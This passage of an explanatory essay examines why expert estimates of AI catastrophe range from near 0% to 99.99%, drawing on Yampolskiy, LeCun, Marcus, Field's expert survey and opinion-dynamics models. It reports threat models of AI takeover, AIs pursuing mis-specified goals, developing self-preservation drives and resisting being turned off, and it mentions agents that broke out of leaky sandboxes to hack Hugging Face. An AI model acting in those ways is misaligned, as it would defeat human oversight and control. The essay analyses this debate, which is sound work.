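- People can't specify exactly what they want, so the AI may pursue a poor substitute, as King Midas got the golden touch he asked for.
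- Training may produce goals that differ from the ones its designers specified.
- Once an AI has taken control, nobody can correct the mistake, so alignment has to work on the first critical try.

An argument that survival requires many things to go right can easily give a high estimate of catastrophe. If ten things must go right and each has an 80% chance, multiplying the probabilities gives an 11% chance of survival and an 89% chance of catastrophe. Joe Carlsmith's method instead multiplies the probabilities of the steps needed for catastrophe, so ten steps at 80% each would give an 11% chance of catastrophe. Two people can therefore multiply the same numbers and reach very different estimates because they disagree about which outcome requires every step to happen.

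Neither calculation is reliable if the steps depend on one another. A breakthrough in alignment, for example, could make several conditions for survival much more likely at once, which would make the 89% estimate too high.

Yampolskiy thinks a less intelligent being can't indefinitely control or predict a vastly more intelligent one, which is a stronger claim than that alignment is difficult. His argument depends heavily on the word "indefinitely", because even a modest annual risk adds up. A constant risk of 6.7% a year produces a 99.9% chance of catastrophe within a century, but only about 19% within three years. The three-year figure is close to Paul Christiano's 15% for irreversible loss of control over the same length of time, although the outcomes differ and neither man assumes a constant risk.

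His conclusion also explains why more safety research doesn't lower his estimate. If control is impossible in principle, better methods of control can only postpone its loss, and only a decision not to build superintelligence would remove the danger. The Singju Post (2026) describes him as urging developers to turn to narrow AI, systems built for particular tasks, before general superintelligence arrives.

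People near 0% reject an early step in the argument for catastrophe. Andreessen denies that a machine can want anything. LeCun thinks AI does what people design and tell it to do, so he sees dangerous behaviour as an engineering fault that better design can fix. He said the agents that hacked Hugging Face were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

Gary Marcus accepts more of the argument but still doesn't conclude that AI will cause extinction. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) expects superintelligence eventually. But he doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over, or will be soon, and he thinks people could probably unplug them if they tried. He also argues that even a hostile superintelligence would need some way to kill every human. If someone gave a 5% chance to each of these three steps (machines try to take over, people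 fail to stop them, and the machines can kill everyone), the chance of extinction would be about 0.01%. Marcus gives no such figures, but they show how several ordinary doubts can together make someone nearly certain that extinction won't happen.

Growiec and Prettner point out that an AI takeover requires no consciousness or hostility, only a conflict between the AI's objectives and people's, so the toaster comparison doesn't address their argument. LeCun's remark about the agents could support them, since an AI that does exactly what it was asked can still do something nobody wanted. LeCun can reply that engineers have found the leaky sandboxes and can now fix them, which is how other technologies became safer. The pessimists would say that this works only while the agents are too weak to prevent the fixes.

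The same incident therefore changes neither side's estimate much. If LeCun expected badly designed systems to fail in this way, a failure gives him little evidence about extinction. Even if he regarded some future event as 100 times more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one, his estimate would rise only from 0.01% to about 1%. To reach 10%, he would need evidence 1,111 times more likely in a world heading for catastrophe. Someone at 99% would need evidence 297 times more likely in a safe world to come down to 25%.

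### Why the extremes don't average with each other

Someone who rejects a premise has no reason to average their estimate with those of people who accept it. LeCun sees Yampolskiy's 99.99% as the result of a false assumption, and Yampolskiy can say the same of LeCun's near-zero figure. Geoffrey Hinton, by contrast, took lower estimates into account because he evidently thought the people who made them might be right.

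This reasoning justifies ignoring the other side's estimate only if the person is sure of its premise. Someone who is 90% confident that AI will stay a tool, and would put the risk at 20% if it didn't, should say 2%. To get down to 0.01%, they would have to be 99.95% confident. Anyone who gives an estimate near 0% or 100% is therefore making a claim about their own reliability as well as about AI.

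Field looked for the beliefs behind these disagreements in a survey of 111 AI experts, mostly academics who had published at a major machine-learning conference. Participants rated how far they agreed with nine statements on a five-point scale, and how well they knew various terms from AI safety and machine learning. Field found two clusters of beliefs:

- **AI as a controllable tool:** future AIs won't have goals of their own, people can always turn them off, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated.
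- **AI as an uncontrollable agent:** advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

LeCun and Yampolskiy defend these two positions, but most of the experts weren't that consistent. Forty-three per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. The two shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of participants agreed with both statements, which come from different clusters. The clusters are sets of beliefs that tend to go together, which would also happen if people were spread evenly between the two views.

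The "tool" beliefs were more common among people who knew less about AI safety. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of other experts. Experts more familiar with instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with different goals will seek the same means of achieving them, tended to agree less that the risks are overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers.

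Field suggests that unfamiliarity may cause some of the scepticism. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Participants' views changed little after they read a short passage, whether it was a warning about advanced technology or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. They read for only a few minutes, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if somebody explained the argument. Unfamiliarity can't explain LeCun's scepticism, since he has been arguing with the pessimists for years.

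Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed took part, and those interested in AI safety may have been more willing to answer. Of those who took part, 43% called the risks overstated, but the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 4% to 94%, depending on how the rest would have answered. The comparison between professions is even weaker. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through the same fellowship that supported the survey, and their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests there were only seven of them.

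### Models in which disagreement lasts

If people listen only to those they find reasonable, a group can form a cluster near 10% and leave a few members far outside it. This can happen in a bounded-confidence model, where everyone replaces their estimate each round with the average of all estimates within 15 percentage points of it, including their own.

| Starting estimate | After one round | After two rounds |
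|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% | 8.75% | 10% |
| 10% | 8.75% | 10% |
| 20% | 17.5% | 10% |
| 35% | 35% | 38.75% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 38.75% |
| 95% | 95% | 95% |

After two rounds, four people are at 10%, two are at 38.75% and one is still at 95%. Nobody moves again, because the groups are now more than 15 points apart. The number of people in the 10–25% band has risen from two to four without any new evidence about AI.

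The model explains how someone can stay near 95%, since nobody else is close enough to influence them. But it wrongly predicts that someone at 0% will join the cluster at 10%, which LeCun and Andreessen haven't done. This is partly because the model measures distance in percentage points, which makes 0% and 5% close. If it used log-odds instead, the person at 0% would never average with anyone.

Suppose instead that the person at 0% never changes their estimate, but the others still take it into account. Then the three people who started at 5%, 10% and 20% meet at about 7.3% after three rounds. Their shared estimate then falls by a quarter each round and is below 1% after ten rounds, so the cluster near 10% disappears.

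To prevent this, the others must also keep some weight on their first opinion. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, named after the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen, adds this:

next estimate = s × first estimate + (1 − s) × average of current estimates

Here s is a person's stubbornness, from 0 (no weight on their first estimate) to 1 (no influence from anyone else). If the person at 0% in the same group of four low estimates has an s of 1, their estimate stays fixed. If the other three have an s of 0.5 and all four count equally in the average, the estimates settle at 0%, 6%, 8.5% and 13.5%, so the sceptic still pulls the others down, but not to zero.

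In this model, people can also stay near the extremes while listening to everyone. If all seven people gave 90% of the weight to their first estimate and 10% to the group's average, which is about 31%, the person at 95% would settle at about 89% and the person at 0% at about 3%. To stay below 0.01%, the person at 0% would have to give the group's average less than 1/3,000 of the weight, rather than 10%.

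These models show only what could have happened, and their results depend on assumptions that nobody has measured. If people in the bounded-confidence model listened only to those whose estimates were within 14 points of their own, instead of 15, the low group would settle at about 8.4% and nobody would be in the 10–25% band. In that model, six of the seven people also change their estimates, whereas few of the real people with estimates at two dates clearly changed theirs. High stubbornness would fit that record better, but it would also fit if people never considered one another's estimates. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing whose estimates each person had seen and how much weight they gave them.
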